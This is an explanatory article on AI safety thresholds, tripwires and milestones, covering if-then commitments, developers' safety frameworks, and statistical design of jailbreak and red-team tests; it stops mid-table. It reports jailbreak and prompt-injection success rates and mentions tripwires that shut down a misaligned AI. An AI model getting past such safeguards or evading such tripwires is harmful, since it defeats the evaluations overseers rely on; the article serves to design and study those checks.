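# Graded thresholds and tripwires in AI safety commitments

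## What thresholds, tripwires and milestones are

AI developers, and some of the governments that regulate them, now decide in advance what they will do if a measurement of an AI system reaches a stated level, called a threshold. The measurement may be a score on a test of weapons knowledge, a count of attacks that get past a model's defences, or an estimate of the harm a release could cause. The response may be tighter security, a delayed release or a halt to development. A tripwire is a threshold that obliges a developer or regulator to take an action it chose beforehand. A milestone is a safety goal with a date and a stated test of completion.

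The simplest commitments have a single pass line, and a hypothetical case shows what a second would add. Suppose a developer promises that by 31 December its chatbot will withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model break its own rules. In the final test, hired testers make 200 attempts and 9 succeed (4.5 per cent). If the developer set the pass line at 2 successes, it fails, but it would also fail with 90, so a defence that fails occasionally gets the same verdict as one that fails almost half the time. If the line is 10, the developer passes with 9 successes, just as it would with none.

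Suppose the developer wrote down two levels instead. The milestone counts as met at 2 successes or fewer (the success level), and the developer must halt the release at 20 or more (the serious-failure level). Nine falls in the middle zone, where the developer can't claim the milestone but doesn't have to halt the release. It repairs the defences and tests again. The success level is meant to stop a developer from declaring success too early, and the serious-failure level is meant to stop it from carrying on after a terrible result.

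### If-then commitments

Most thresholds in AI safety are part of an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with the evaluation nonprofit METR in 2023, explained it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

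Karnofsky's running example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The novice is malicious and college-educated, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend but no deep expertise. The "if" part applies once the model's advice would give this person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 per cent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Under the "then" part, the developer may deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice out of it. The developer must also guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the safety training. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

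Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire capability. His follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), proposes six candidates, ranging from weapons advice for non-experts to the automation of AI research. It includes only threats for which safeguards could be hard to build. If a fix is quick and cheap, a developer can apply it as soon as the risk looks plausible and doesn't need to make a conditional promise.

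"Tripwire" has another sense in AI safety. *Tripwire*, an entry by plex and Dakara on the forum LessWrong, defines it as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and shuts the AI down automatically. Karnofsky's tripwire, by contrast, binds people and companies.

The ideal way to test whether a model is near the tripwire would be to give determined novices the model and basic equipment, give a control group only the equipment, and see who produced a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes substitutes that are easier to run, such as laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, or trials in which a human expert plays the part of a future model over chat so that researchers can learn where advice helps most. The most common tests in 2024, such as sets of biology and chemistry questions, were even easier to run and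 were deliberately less difficult than the real task. A model that fails an easy test very probably lacks the dangerous capability, but one that passes may or may not have it.

As models improve, easy tests can no longer show that they are safe, and this has already happened. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all applied stronger safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. Karnofsky had proposed "limit evals" for this situation. These are the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so, such as testing whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Once a model succeeds at those, no practical test could show that it is harmless, and he argues that developers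 should then act as though it may well have the dangerous capability.

A developer can also leave a buffer and act when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. A level set below the danger level for this purpose is called a warning level. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) takes a related approach, using "precursory capabilities" to make existing capability thresholds easier to apply.

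If-then commitments appeal partly for political reasons. People who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who never expect them can sign the same promise, because the second group expects it to require little beyond testing. Karnofsky acknowledges that the method suits risks that arrive as a few discrete catastrophes better than risks that build up through many small incidents, which it handles poorly. He also accepts that early voluntary commitments can contain escape clauses, under which a developer may stop complying if a rival without such a commitment is close to building a more capable model. These clauses could release developers from their commitments when competition is fierce, which is probably when the commitments would matter most.

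### What a threshold can measure

Karnofsky's tripwires are capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated probability or expected size of harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' levels for cyberattacks and finds that OpenAI's depend on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much expected harm the model adds. The same model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's.

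Their formula for expected harm makes the difference concrete. For each route of attack,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from each success. Take some invented numbers. Without AI, 1,000 attempts a year succeed 2 per cent of the time and cost $1 million each, for $20 million in expected harm. With the model's help there are 1,500 attempts and 3 per cent succeed, for $45 million. The model adds $25 million, and a risk threshold would cap that figure. Anterola and colleagues then multiply by a factor for the manner of release. It equals 1 for access through a public programming interface, is lower for restricted access, and can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the weights. A model's capability stays the same under all of these, but its risk does not.

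Using a risk threshold requires estimating every term in the risk calculation. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber inputs as illustrative, and they judged that there was too little evidence on biological weapons to support any number. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers' policies typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds that aviation and nuclear power use. The difficulty of estimating risk may partly explain this.

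Developers can also set thresholds on safeguards, as in the invented jailbreak test. One real measure is the share of attacks that succeed within a given number of attempts. Bengio and colleagues found that prompt injections, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time within ten attempts against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025.

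Finally, a threshold can apply to a model's behaviour, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it could do, such as how often it deceives its users or exceeds its permissions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), has signatories define risk tiers by capability and lets them add these tendencies, which it calls "propensities", and estimates of risk.

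Results across these kinds are easy to misread because the danger lies above the threshold on a capability test and below it on a safety test. A model that solves 90 per cent of the problems in a test of virus-handling skill may need stronger safeguards, whereas a model that refuses 90 per cent of requests for help with a weapon is doing better than one that refuses 50 per cent.

Weak testing makes a developer's results look reassuring, whether the test measures a model's capabilities or its safeguards. A capable model gets a low capability score if testers use poor prompts or withhold tools, and testers who make little effort to jailbreak a model find few jailbreaks. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns of the first problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of the second, noting that testers with limited access or resources often miss bugs, so a failure to find risks does not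 show that the risks are low.

### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Another way to sort measurements is by how far they are from the harm to be avoided. Inputs are the money, staff and computing power a developer puts into safety. Outputs are what a model or a safety programme produces, such as test scores or vulnerabilities fixed. Outcomes are the results in the world, above all harm avoided.

Nearly all the thresholds above use output-based indicators, which measure outputs as a proxy for the risk itself. The argument for them is mainly that the alternatives are worse. Inputs such as safety spending are a poor guide because a developer can double its safety budget without reducing the risk. Outcomes are what matter, but nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen, and a threshold based on deaths from engineered pandemics would trigger far too late. Outputs can be measured before release,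 when a halt can still prevent harm.

But they can be hard to interpret. If a security team fixes 40 vulnerabilities this quarter after fixing 10 last quarter, it may have got better at repairs, searched harder, or inherited a product with more vulnerabilities. Karnofsky points out a similar problem with capability tests, which a model can pass in a controlled setting without materially raising risk in the real world.

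Risk thresholds have the same limitation. Anterola and colleagues classify Google DeepMind's cyber level as outcome-based, but the outcome is a forecast. Their own method uses benchmark scores as proxies for a model's ability to help estimate harm. For automated AI research, they base their proposed threshold on the observed rate of AI progress instead of expected harm.

### From one policy to twelve

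A safety framework is a developer's policy on severe risks, including its thresholds and responses. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), the next three came from OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Magic, a coding start-up, in July 2024.

Under the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish frameworks of their own, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to monitor how close its models come to them, and to explain how it chose them. A company that cannot keep a model's risks below its thresholds commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. The thresholds define a serious-failure level, but the commitments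 set no matching success level. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations also agreed at the summit to work together on shared risk thresholds.

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six Seoul signatories that had published nothing, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. It also includes two signatories, IBM and Samsung, whose documents METR does not count as frameworks for severe risks.

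In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues still put the number of developers with published frameworks at twelve. The number may now be higher, since California requires large developers to publish one. Existing frameworks have also been revised. METR compared version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but its *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4. Doubts about the frameworks' substance remain. In its report card, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, acknowledged that five leading developers had issued fuller frameworks but judged that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

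None of the twelve frameworks appears to state both a success level and a serious-failure level in numbers for the same measure, judging by the summary of them in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The summary may omit a level given in an annex, and some of the frameworks have changed since. Naver, the South Korean internet company, comes closest. It deploys a system it rates low-risk and monitors it afterwards, restricts or withholds one with an identified risk, and does not deploy one it rates high-risk. Meta has a similar scale, from release with safeguards, through no release, to a stop in development. Magic and xAI set numerical thresholds on benchmarks, but the summary lists no success level for either company. If a model crosses Magic's threshold, the company runs dangerous-capability tests and adds security and deployment safeguards, or halts development. xAI applies heightened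 safeguards in high-risk scenarios. All of these levels grade how dangerous a model is, not how far safety work has come, so even Naver's lowest tier permits release without marking a safety goal as achieved.

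## How a two-level threshold decides

Comparing a test result with two levels takes seconds, but it is hard to decide beforehand what to count and how many times to test, and to know what to do if the result falls between the levels.

### From test to verdict

In the jailbreak test, a breach is an attempt that gets past the defences. Before testing starts, the developer writes down what counts as a breach, who will make the attempts, how many they will make, and the two levels. After the testers count the breaches, the developer claims the milestone, carries out the strong response or follows its instructions for the middle zone, depending on the count. The developer must not change any of these terms after seeing the count, because a team can usually find a reason to discard some of the breaches it has recorded.

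Counting also needs a rule, because language models answer with some randomness and may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt. The two disagreed on about 7.5 per cent of prompts, and the paper recommends collecting at least three answers per prompt. For a jailbreak test, though, the majority verdict may be the wrong measure, since an attacker needs only one bad answer and can ask again.

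It matters whether harmful results are counted by prompt or by response. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, examines the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported a harmful response on 4 of 328 test prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

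Software teams already use two-level thresholds to decide whether to release applications built on language models. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a framework in which a new version must pass at least 95 per cent of its safety tests. A pass rate below 66.5 per cent counts as a critical failure, and anything in between puts the release on hold while people investigate. The framework sets every critical level at 70 per cent of the target. On safety, the share of failed tests can therefore grow from 5 to 33.5 per cent, nearly sevenfold, before the failure counts as critical. On citing sources, where the target is 80 per cent, it can grow only from 20 to 44 per cent, just over double. Because the formula allows proportionally more growth in failures when the target is stricter, it seems a poor way to set a serious-failure level for severe risks.

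### What a commitment must say about the middle zone

A middling result may mean that the test was too small to give a clear answer, in which case more testing helps. It may also mean that the system really is mediocre, which more testing would only confirm.

A confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a count, helps to show whether a result between the two levels calls for more testing or for repairs. Suppose the success level is 1 per cent of attacks getting through and the serious-failure level is 5 per cent. For Claude 2's 4 prompts in 328, Kaur calculates a 95 per cent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent. If those were jailbreak attempts, the result would rule out the serious-failure level but not show whether the model had reached the success level, so the developer should test more. In an invented case with 9 breaches in 200 and levels at 1 and 10 per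 cent, the interval is roughly 2 to 8 per cent, entirely between the two levels. That developer should repair the defences rather than test more.

A commitment should therefore state how many more attempts the testers will make after an unclear result, and whether earlier attempts still count. It should also state what the developer may do in the meantime. Partial safeguards might include restricting the model to vetted customers or adding human review of suspicious conversations. The commitment also needs a deadline and a default verdict in case the result is still between the two levels by then. If the default is release, an unclear result only delays release, whereas if the default is a halt, the developer has to reach the success level by the deadline or stop.

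When a commitment doesn't cover results between the two levels, the developer decides how to interpret them, probably with a launch date approaching. It can carry on after any result short of the serious-failure level, so in practice that level is the only threshold. The developer can also leave the milestone open for years, neither met nor failed, or retest until it gets a lucky result.

Inspectors of manufactured goods have long had rules for suppliers whose quality declines. Under the US military's sampling standard, a buyer moves to a tighter inspection plan when evidence suggests that the goods fall short of the agreed quality, according to *Choosing a Sampling Plan* from NIST, the US standards institute. An AI commitment could similarly require a cleaner result on the next test after two middling results in a row.

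### Two ways to be wrong

Any test that uses a sample can fail a safe system or pass an unsafe one. Acceptance sampling, the branch of statistics that factories use to judge deliveries, controls both errors by setting two quality levels. An inspector draws n items from a delivery and accepts it if at most c are defective. The producer wants deliveries at the better level (the "acceptable quality level") to almost always pass, while the buyer wants those at the worse level (the "lot tolerance percent defective") to almost never pass.

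Statisticians call the chance of rejecting a delivery at the better level the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting one at the worse level the consumer's risk. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter, gives the customary values as 5 per cent for the producer's risk and 10 per cent for the consumer's. In AI, the developer corresponds to the producer and the public to the consumer. With the customary values, the public would then face a higher chance of a harmful error than the developer, which seems backwards for severe risks.

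NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the formula. If each attempt gets through with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of passing = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = 0 to k = c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n attempts are breaches. A developer who wants both errors below 5 per cent needs an n and a c that make this chance at least 95 per cent at the better rate and at most 5 per cent at the worse one.

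With levels at 1 and 5 per cent, a test of 190 attempts that allows at most four breaches keeps both errors under 5 per cent. At a true rate of 1 per cent, the chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 breaches are 14.82, 28.43, 27.14, 17.18 and 8.11 per cent. These add up to 95.68 per cent, so a model at this rate fails the test about 4.3 per cent of the time. A model with a true rate of 5 per cent passes only 3.7 per cent of the time. The smallest test that meets the same error limits has 181 attempts and also allows four breaches.

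| True share of attacks that get through | Chance of passing (at most 4 breaches in 190) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 95.7% |
| 2% | 66.8% |
| 3% | 32.3% |
| 4% | 12.0% |
| 5% | 3.7% |

The four-breach limit works because it lies between the breach counts expected at the two rates, which are about 2 (1 per cent of 190) and 9 or 10 (5 per cent). Using the desired rate itself as the cut-off makes a wrong result much more likely. In the earlier example, where a model passes with 2 breaches or fewer in 200, a model with a true rate of exactly 1 per cent would not pass about a third of the time. A model with a true rate of 10 per cent would not trigger the halt at 20 breaches almost half the time.

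Passing the 190-attempt test is good evidence that the attack success rate is below 5 per cent, but it doesn't show that the rate is below 1 per cent. Even if no attack succeeds in 190 attempts, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1.6 per cent. A developer needs a larger test to claim that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks succeed.

The decision also depends on who bears the burden of proof for a halt. If the developer must halt whenever the test can't rule out a rate of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, 5 breaches in 190 trigger a halt. If it must halt only when the test shows, with the same confidence, that the rate is above 5 per cent, it takes 16. Under the second rule, a model with a true rate of 8 per cent would avoid a halt more than half the time. A commitment that names 5 per cent without specifying which rule applies leaves it largely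 undecided when the developer must halt.

The two errors needn't be equally bad either. Under Kaur's standard of evidence, if releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are 1 to L or lower. If L is 100 and the odds start out even, the test must shift them by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a rate of 1 per cent and "safe" means a rate of 0.5 per cent, that takes 915 attempts with a perfect record.

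### How many trials a claim needs

A tester needs 299 trials without a breach to say with 95 per cent confidence that the breach rate is below 1 per cent. A model that breaches 1 per cent of the time has a 4.95 per cent chance (0.99^299) of getting through 299 trials without one, and a chance just above 5 per cent of getting through 298. The number of clean trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate, so a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 and a rate of one in a million takes about three million (2,995,731 by the exact formula). An automated tester making one attempt a second would need 35 days to run three million trials, and a team of human experts could never run that many.

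Requiring zero breaches also fails many good models. A model that lets through 0.1 per cent of attacks, a tenth of the permitted rate, would still have about a one-in-four chance of at least one breach in 299 attempts. The tester can allow one breach, but then needs 473 attempts to support the same claim.

Most public safety tests are too small to detect rare failures reliably. Kaur reviewed eight and found that the largest had 2,100 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520, so a model that fails one time in a thousand would get a perfect score on it 59 per cent of the time. For a model that fails 1 per cent of the time, the chance of a perfect score is below 5 per cent on seven of the eight tests.

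Using skilled attackers can reduce the number of tests needed. Kaur considers a team that would break an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. If this team tries and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, and two independent failures cut them by a factor of 81. If the harm is rare, a passive list of prompts would need thousands of entries to match one such campaign. However, somebody has to measure the 90 per cent rate by testing the team on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. The 10 per cent rate is even harder to estimate.

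All of these figures assume independent trials. The British standard *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* makes the same assumption about defects in goods, but jailbreak prompts often violate it because testers write many variations on a few templates. If one variation works, others on the same template probably will too. The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per template and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten attempts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 190 attempts carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation. By this reckoning, an expert who makes a hundred attempts, adjusting each in light of the last, has run only one trial.

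The trials must also represent the attacks the developer cares about, because three million clean trials provide no evidence about a kind of attack that nobody tried.

### Testing until the answer is clear

Factories found that testing in stages was cheaper than running one large test. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis*, early schemes took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. Under one such plan in the US rules for inspecting food containers, as CustomsMobile reproduces them, inspectors check 228 containers. They accept the lot if they find no defects, reject it if they find three or more, and check more containers if they find one or two.

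*Attribute Sampling Plans* works through such a plan for a delivery of 1,000 items, with quality levels of 1 and 5 per cent defective. The inspector examines 88 items, accepts the delivery if there are 0 or 1 defects and rejects it if there are 4 or more. If there are 2 or 3, the inspector examines another 88 items and accepts if the two samples together have no more than 4 defects. A delivery that is 1 per cent defective passes 98 per cent of the time, and one that is 5 per cent defective passes 8 per cent of the time. A single-sample plan that protects the buyer about as well needs 134 items. The two-stage plan needs fewer on average, whatever the quality of the delivery. According to the chapter, the method is hard to use when results take days. The same problem would arise in any AI evaluation that involves laboratory work.

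The statistician Abraham Wald extended the idea by letting the inspector decide after every item. Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, traces the work to a question that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis encountered as wartime analysts at Columbia University. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes a rule for gathering cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator can set the risk of each error, and after each case either accepts, rejects or keeps testing.

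Under this rule, the tester keeps a running score. In the jailbreak example, a breach is five times as likely if the true rate is 5 per cent as if it is 1 per cent, so each breach adds the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.609. A failed attempt is slightly less likely at the higher rate (0.95 against 0.99), so it subtracts about 0.041. To keep the chance of each kind of error at roughly 5 per cent, the tester fails the model if the score reaches 2.944, passes it if the score falls to −2.944, and otherwise continues testing. The 2.944 is the natural logarithm of 0.95 divided by 0.05.

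Under these settings, 72 clean attempts in a row are enough to pass. One breach raises the requirement to 112 attempts, and a second raises it to 152. Two breaches in the first 8 attempts fail the model, as do three in the first 48. Wald's approximations give an average of about 107 attempts for a model with a breach rate of exactly 1 per cent and 64 for one at exactly 5 per cent. The true averages are somewhat higher, because a breach can push the score well past the line, but they are still below the 181 attempts required by the smallest fixed test. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer attempts on average at those two breach rates.

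The 72 clean attempts are enough to choose between rates of 1 and 5 per cent, but showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299. The number needed also depends on how much error the tester will accept. Accendo Reliability, a website for engineers, works through the same example with a 10 per cent chance of rejecting good items and a 20 per cent chance of accepting bad ones, and that test requires only 37 clean items.

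Wald's "keep testing" corresponds only to the part of the middle zone that comes from having too little evidence. As attempts accumulate, the range of observed rates that leaves the matter undecided narrows, from roughly 0.7–4.3 per cent after 100 attempts to 2.1–2.9 per cent after 400. A model whose true rate is 2.5 per cent will therefore eventually pass or fail, more or less by luck. That is acceptable in a factory where the manager doesn't mind whether a marginal delivery is accepted or rejected. The difference may well matter in a safety commitment, which then needs a third verdict that is still possible after a large test, namely that the rate is between the levels and the system needs repair.

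Two recent papers on language models use versions of the two-level threshold. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) classifies a model update as an improvement, a decline or no change within a tolerance. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) labels a claim about a system's rate of false releases as supported, refuted or inconclusive, using limits of 5 and 10 per cent fixed in advance.

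A sequential test needs a cap on the number of attempts, since an unlucky run can go on for a long time, and a default verdict if it reaches the cap. A developer can't simply repeat the fixed 190-attempt test and stop at the first pass, because each repeat gives the model another chance to pass. A model with a true rate of 5 per cent has a 1 in 27 chance of passing a single try, but a 31 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten. At a true rate of 3 per cent, the chance is 69 per cent after only three tries. "Anytime-valid" methods avoid this problem by keeping the error rate below its limit no matter when the tester stops. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to make model testing cheaper, also requires a valid sequential rule for stopping early and cautions that the savings depend on difficulty. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) finds that the testing saved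 often outweighs the extra computing for repeated checks.

### How far below the danger level to set a warning

With capabilities, time is also a problem, because a developer that learns of a dangerous ability on the day it appears may need months to build the safeguards. A warning level gives the developer that time, and simple algebra shows how low the level must be.

Suppose a capability doubles every d months, the developer tests every t months, and safeguards take s months to prepare. In the worst case, the capability passes the warning level just after a test. The developer doesn't find out for t months, and the safeguards take another s. By then the capability has grown by a factor of 2^((t + s)/d). For the safeguards to be ready in time, that growth must take it no further than the danger level, so

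warning level = danger level × 2^(−(t + s)/d)

Suppose a capability doubles every four months (d = 4), tests are three months apart (t = 3), and safeguards take five months to prepare (s = 5). The capability doubles twice in the combined eight months, so the warning level is a quarter of the danger level. If the danger level were completing certain tasks that take an expert 40 hours, the warning level would be 10 hours. At the next test the model might manage tasks of almost 17 hours, and five months later it would reach 40, just as the safeguards were ready.

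Testing monthly instead of every three months would raise the warning level to 35 per cent of the danger level. Cutting the preparation time from five months to one would raise it to 50 per cent. Developers would like a higher warning level because it means fewer early alarms, so they have a reason to test often and prepare safeguards in advance.

The formula is sensitive to the doubling time, which nobody knows in advance. If the developer assumes four months but the doubling time is actually three, the capability reaches the danger level after six months and the safeguards arrive two months late. Weak testing has a similar effect. If the tests bring out only half of what a model can do, the warning level has to be halved, from a quarter of the danger level to an eighth in this example.

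Capabilities don't grow smoothly, either. A developer's new model may be three times as capable as its last one, jumping from just under a quarter of the danger level to almost three quarters. At the trend rate of growth, the developer would then have less than two months to prepare safeguards that take five. The formula also applies only to quantities that can keep doubling, such as the length of task a model can complete, and not to test scores, since a score of 60 per cent can't double.

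A developer that is willing to pause has some protection against these errors. If the safeguards are late, it can stop training or hold back the model until they are ready, so setting the warning level too high causes a delay. If it doesn't pause, the same mistake leaves it running a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

### One line, two lines or a sliding scale

A single threshold is easy to understand and leaves the developer little room to argue. It suits decisions that really are yes or no, provided the test is large enough that luck rarely settles the result. It works less well for systems near the threshold. In the 190-attempt test, a model passes with four breaches and fails with five. A model with a true breach rate of 2.5 per cent passes 48 per cent of the time, so its result depends largely on chance.

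Two lines let the developer treat such a model as uncertain or mediocre. Some evidence suggests that a review zone helps. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated release decisions for systems that look up documents before answering, using between 20 and 200 test items. A single-line rule that approved a new version if its pass rate was no more than three points below the old one's let through 29 to 42 per cent of versions that had got worse. The paper's own gate, which estimates the probability of a decline and refers doubtful cases for review, let through 22 to 35 per cent. That is better but not very reassuring, and a review zone can't make up for a test that is too small. Two lines also take more negotiation, and a developer can stay in the middle zone indefinitely if it has no deadline.

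On a sliding scale, the response grows with the measurement. A developer might give all customers access to a model with a breach rate of 1 per cent and none access at 5 per cent, with access falling evenly in between, so that a model at 2 per cent would reach three quarters of them. One disputed breach in 190 would then change access by about 13 percentage points instead of reversing the decision, and the developer would have less to gain from getting a result just below a threshold. But many responses can't be graded. A developer can't publish half of a model's weights and take them back later, and a training run either continues or stops. Outsiders would also find it harder to check whether a developer had responded enough than to check whether it had halted.

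The designs can be combined. Access could change gradually with the result in the middle zone, while a result at the serious-failure level would always require a halt, and the milestone could not be claimed until the result reached the success level. The right levels depend on how much harm each breach could do.

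## Where to set the levels

A jailbreak rate of 1 per cent may be harmless in a model that can only help with essays and disastrous in one that can help build a weapon. To choose a level, a developer has to decide how much harm is acceptable and then work out which test result corresponds to that amount of harm.

### Two uses for a risk threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes two ways to use a limit on risk. The first is to apply it directly. A developer estimates the harm a release would cause and, if the estimate is above the limit, adds safeguards and estimates again. Most industries that have risk thresholds use them this way. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

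The other use comes earlier, when the developer chooses its capability thresholds. It first sets the limit, say on the yearly chance that its model helps terrorists obtain a biological weapon. It then builds a risk model, which maps the steps from a model's capabilities to that harm, and looks for the level of capability at which the chance would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer then only has to test whether a new model reaches it. US nuclear regulators similarly use safety goals to judge which new requirements power plants need.

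Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers rely mainly on the second use for now, because a model's capabilities can be measured far more reliably than the harm it will cause. Harm is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to learn from, and because knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, who know more about the attackers. But if a developer chooses capability thresholds without any limit on risk, it could unknowingly tolerate ten times as much harm from one capability as from another, and so spend its safety budget in the wrong place. A limit in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would help the developer notice the difference.

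Applying the limit directly helps most when a capability threshold is out of date or in the wrong place, since an estimate of the overall risk may reveal a danger that the capability tests miss. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest combining the limit with capability thresholds, but they don't want either to be a strict rule while the risk estimates are so unreliable. A developer whose estimate exceeds the limit might have to run further in-depth tests, or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release. If the estimates improve, developers can give them more weight.

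### Two limits, and a duty in between

British safety regulators have long used two limits on risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, the nuclear industry's limits treat a risk of death to a member of the public as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle dates from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, and regulators of shipping, spaceflight and American nuclear plants have since used it.

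Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being killed by it in a given year, so the plant kills one person every two years on average. A filter would halve the risk for 20 years and save about five lives. The operator has to fit the filter if it costs £1 million, or £200,000 per life, but can probably refuse if it costs £10 billion, or £2 billion per life.

The upper limit resembles a serious-failure level and the lower one a success level, but the middle zone carries a continuing duty to reduce risk. Under such a rule, an AI developer could release a model with a middling level of risk but would have to keep adding safeguards as long as they were worth their cost. Critics of ALARP call it vague and say it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. The vagueness would probably be worse in AI, because nobody can yet say with much confidence how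 many lives a safeguard saves.

The British figures may not transfer to AI either. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and many limit an individual's yearly risk of death to 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits vary widely. One survey that Koessler and colleagues cite found that British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept a yearly chance of 1 in a million, while Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels accept 1 in 100 billion. An AI developer looking for a precedent could therefore choose one regulator's limit that is 100,000 times looser than another's.

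Regulators could weigh costs against benefits instead, but few have done so systematically. Shipping regulators borrowed from aviation a ratio of benefits to deaths, and measured the benefits by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI if much of its benefit came from scientific advances that developers can't charge for.

A limit also needs a stated scope. The US government once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards in a rocket launch. It later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the sum of the earlier limits. Similarly, a developer that applies its limit separately to ten kinds of attack could tolerate ten times as much risk as a rival that applies the same limit to all ten combined.

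AI experts are unsure how many thresholds there should be and whether they should be numerical. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they disagreed with having a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks (−0.67), though some may only have wanted separate thresholds for different harms. On having two thresholds, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risks, 23.6 per cent were neutral and another 9.3 per cent said they didn't know. On whether thresholds should be quantitative or at least expressed as numerical ranges, 32.2 per cent were neutral, the highest share for any statement.

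### The expected-harm model, worked through

Anterola and colleagues carry out the whole calculation for cyberattacks. They apply their expected-harm formula to ten routes of attack, with and without the model's help:

added harm = Σ s × (N × P × h with AI − N × P × h without AI), summed over the routes

As before, N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance of success, and h is the harm from each success. The release factor, s, can differ between routes.

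On one route, criminals break into a large company's network and hold its data to ransom. Without AI, Anterola and colleagues put the harm at

50,000 attempts × 0.50 × $4 million = $100 billion a year

They then suppose that the public can use a model as capable as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026. They assume that it leads to 10 per cent more attempts and that 60 per cent of these succeed, so it adds

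0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The 60 per cent comes from a test in which the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and completed it in 6 of 10 runs. The ten routes together add $67.9 billion. Other forms of release change the result:

| Form of release | Factor for the ransom route | Added harm, ransom route | Added harm, all ten routes |
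|---|---|---|---|
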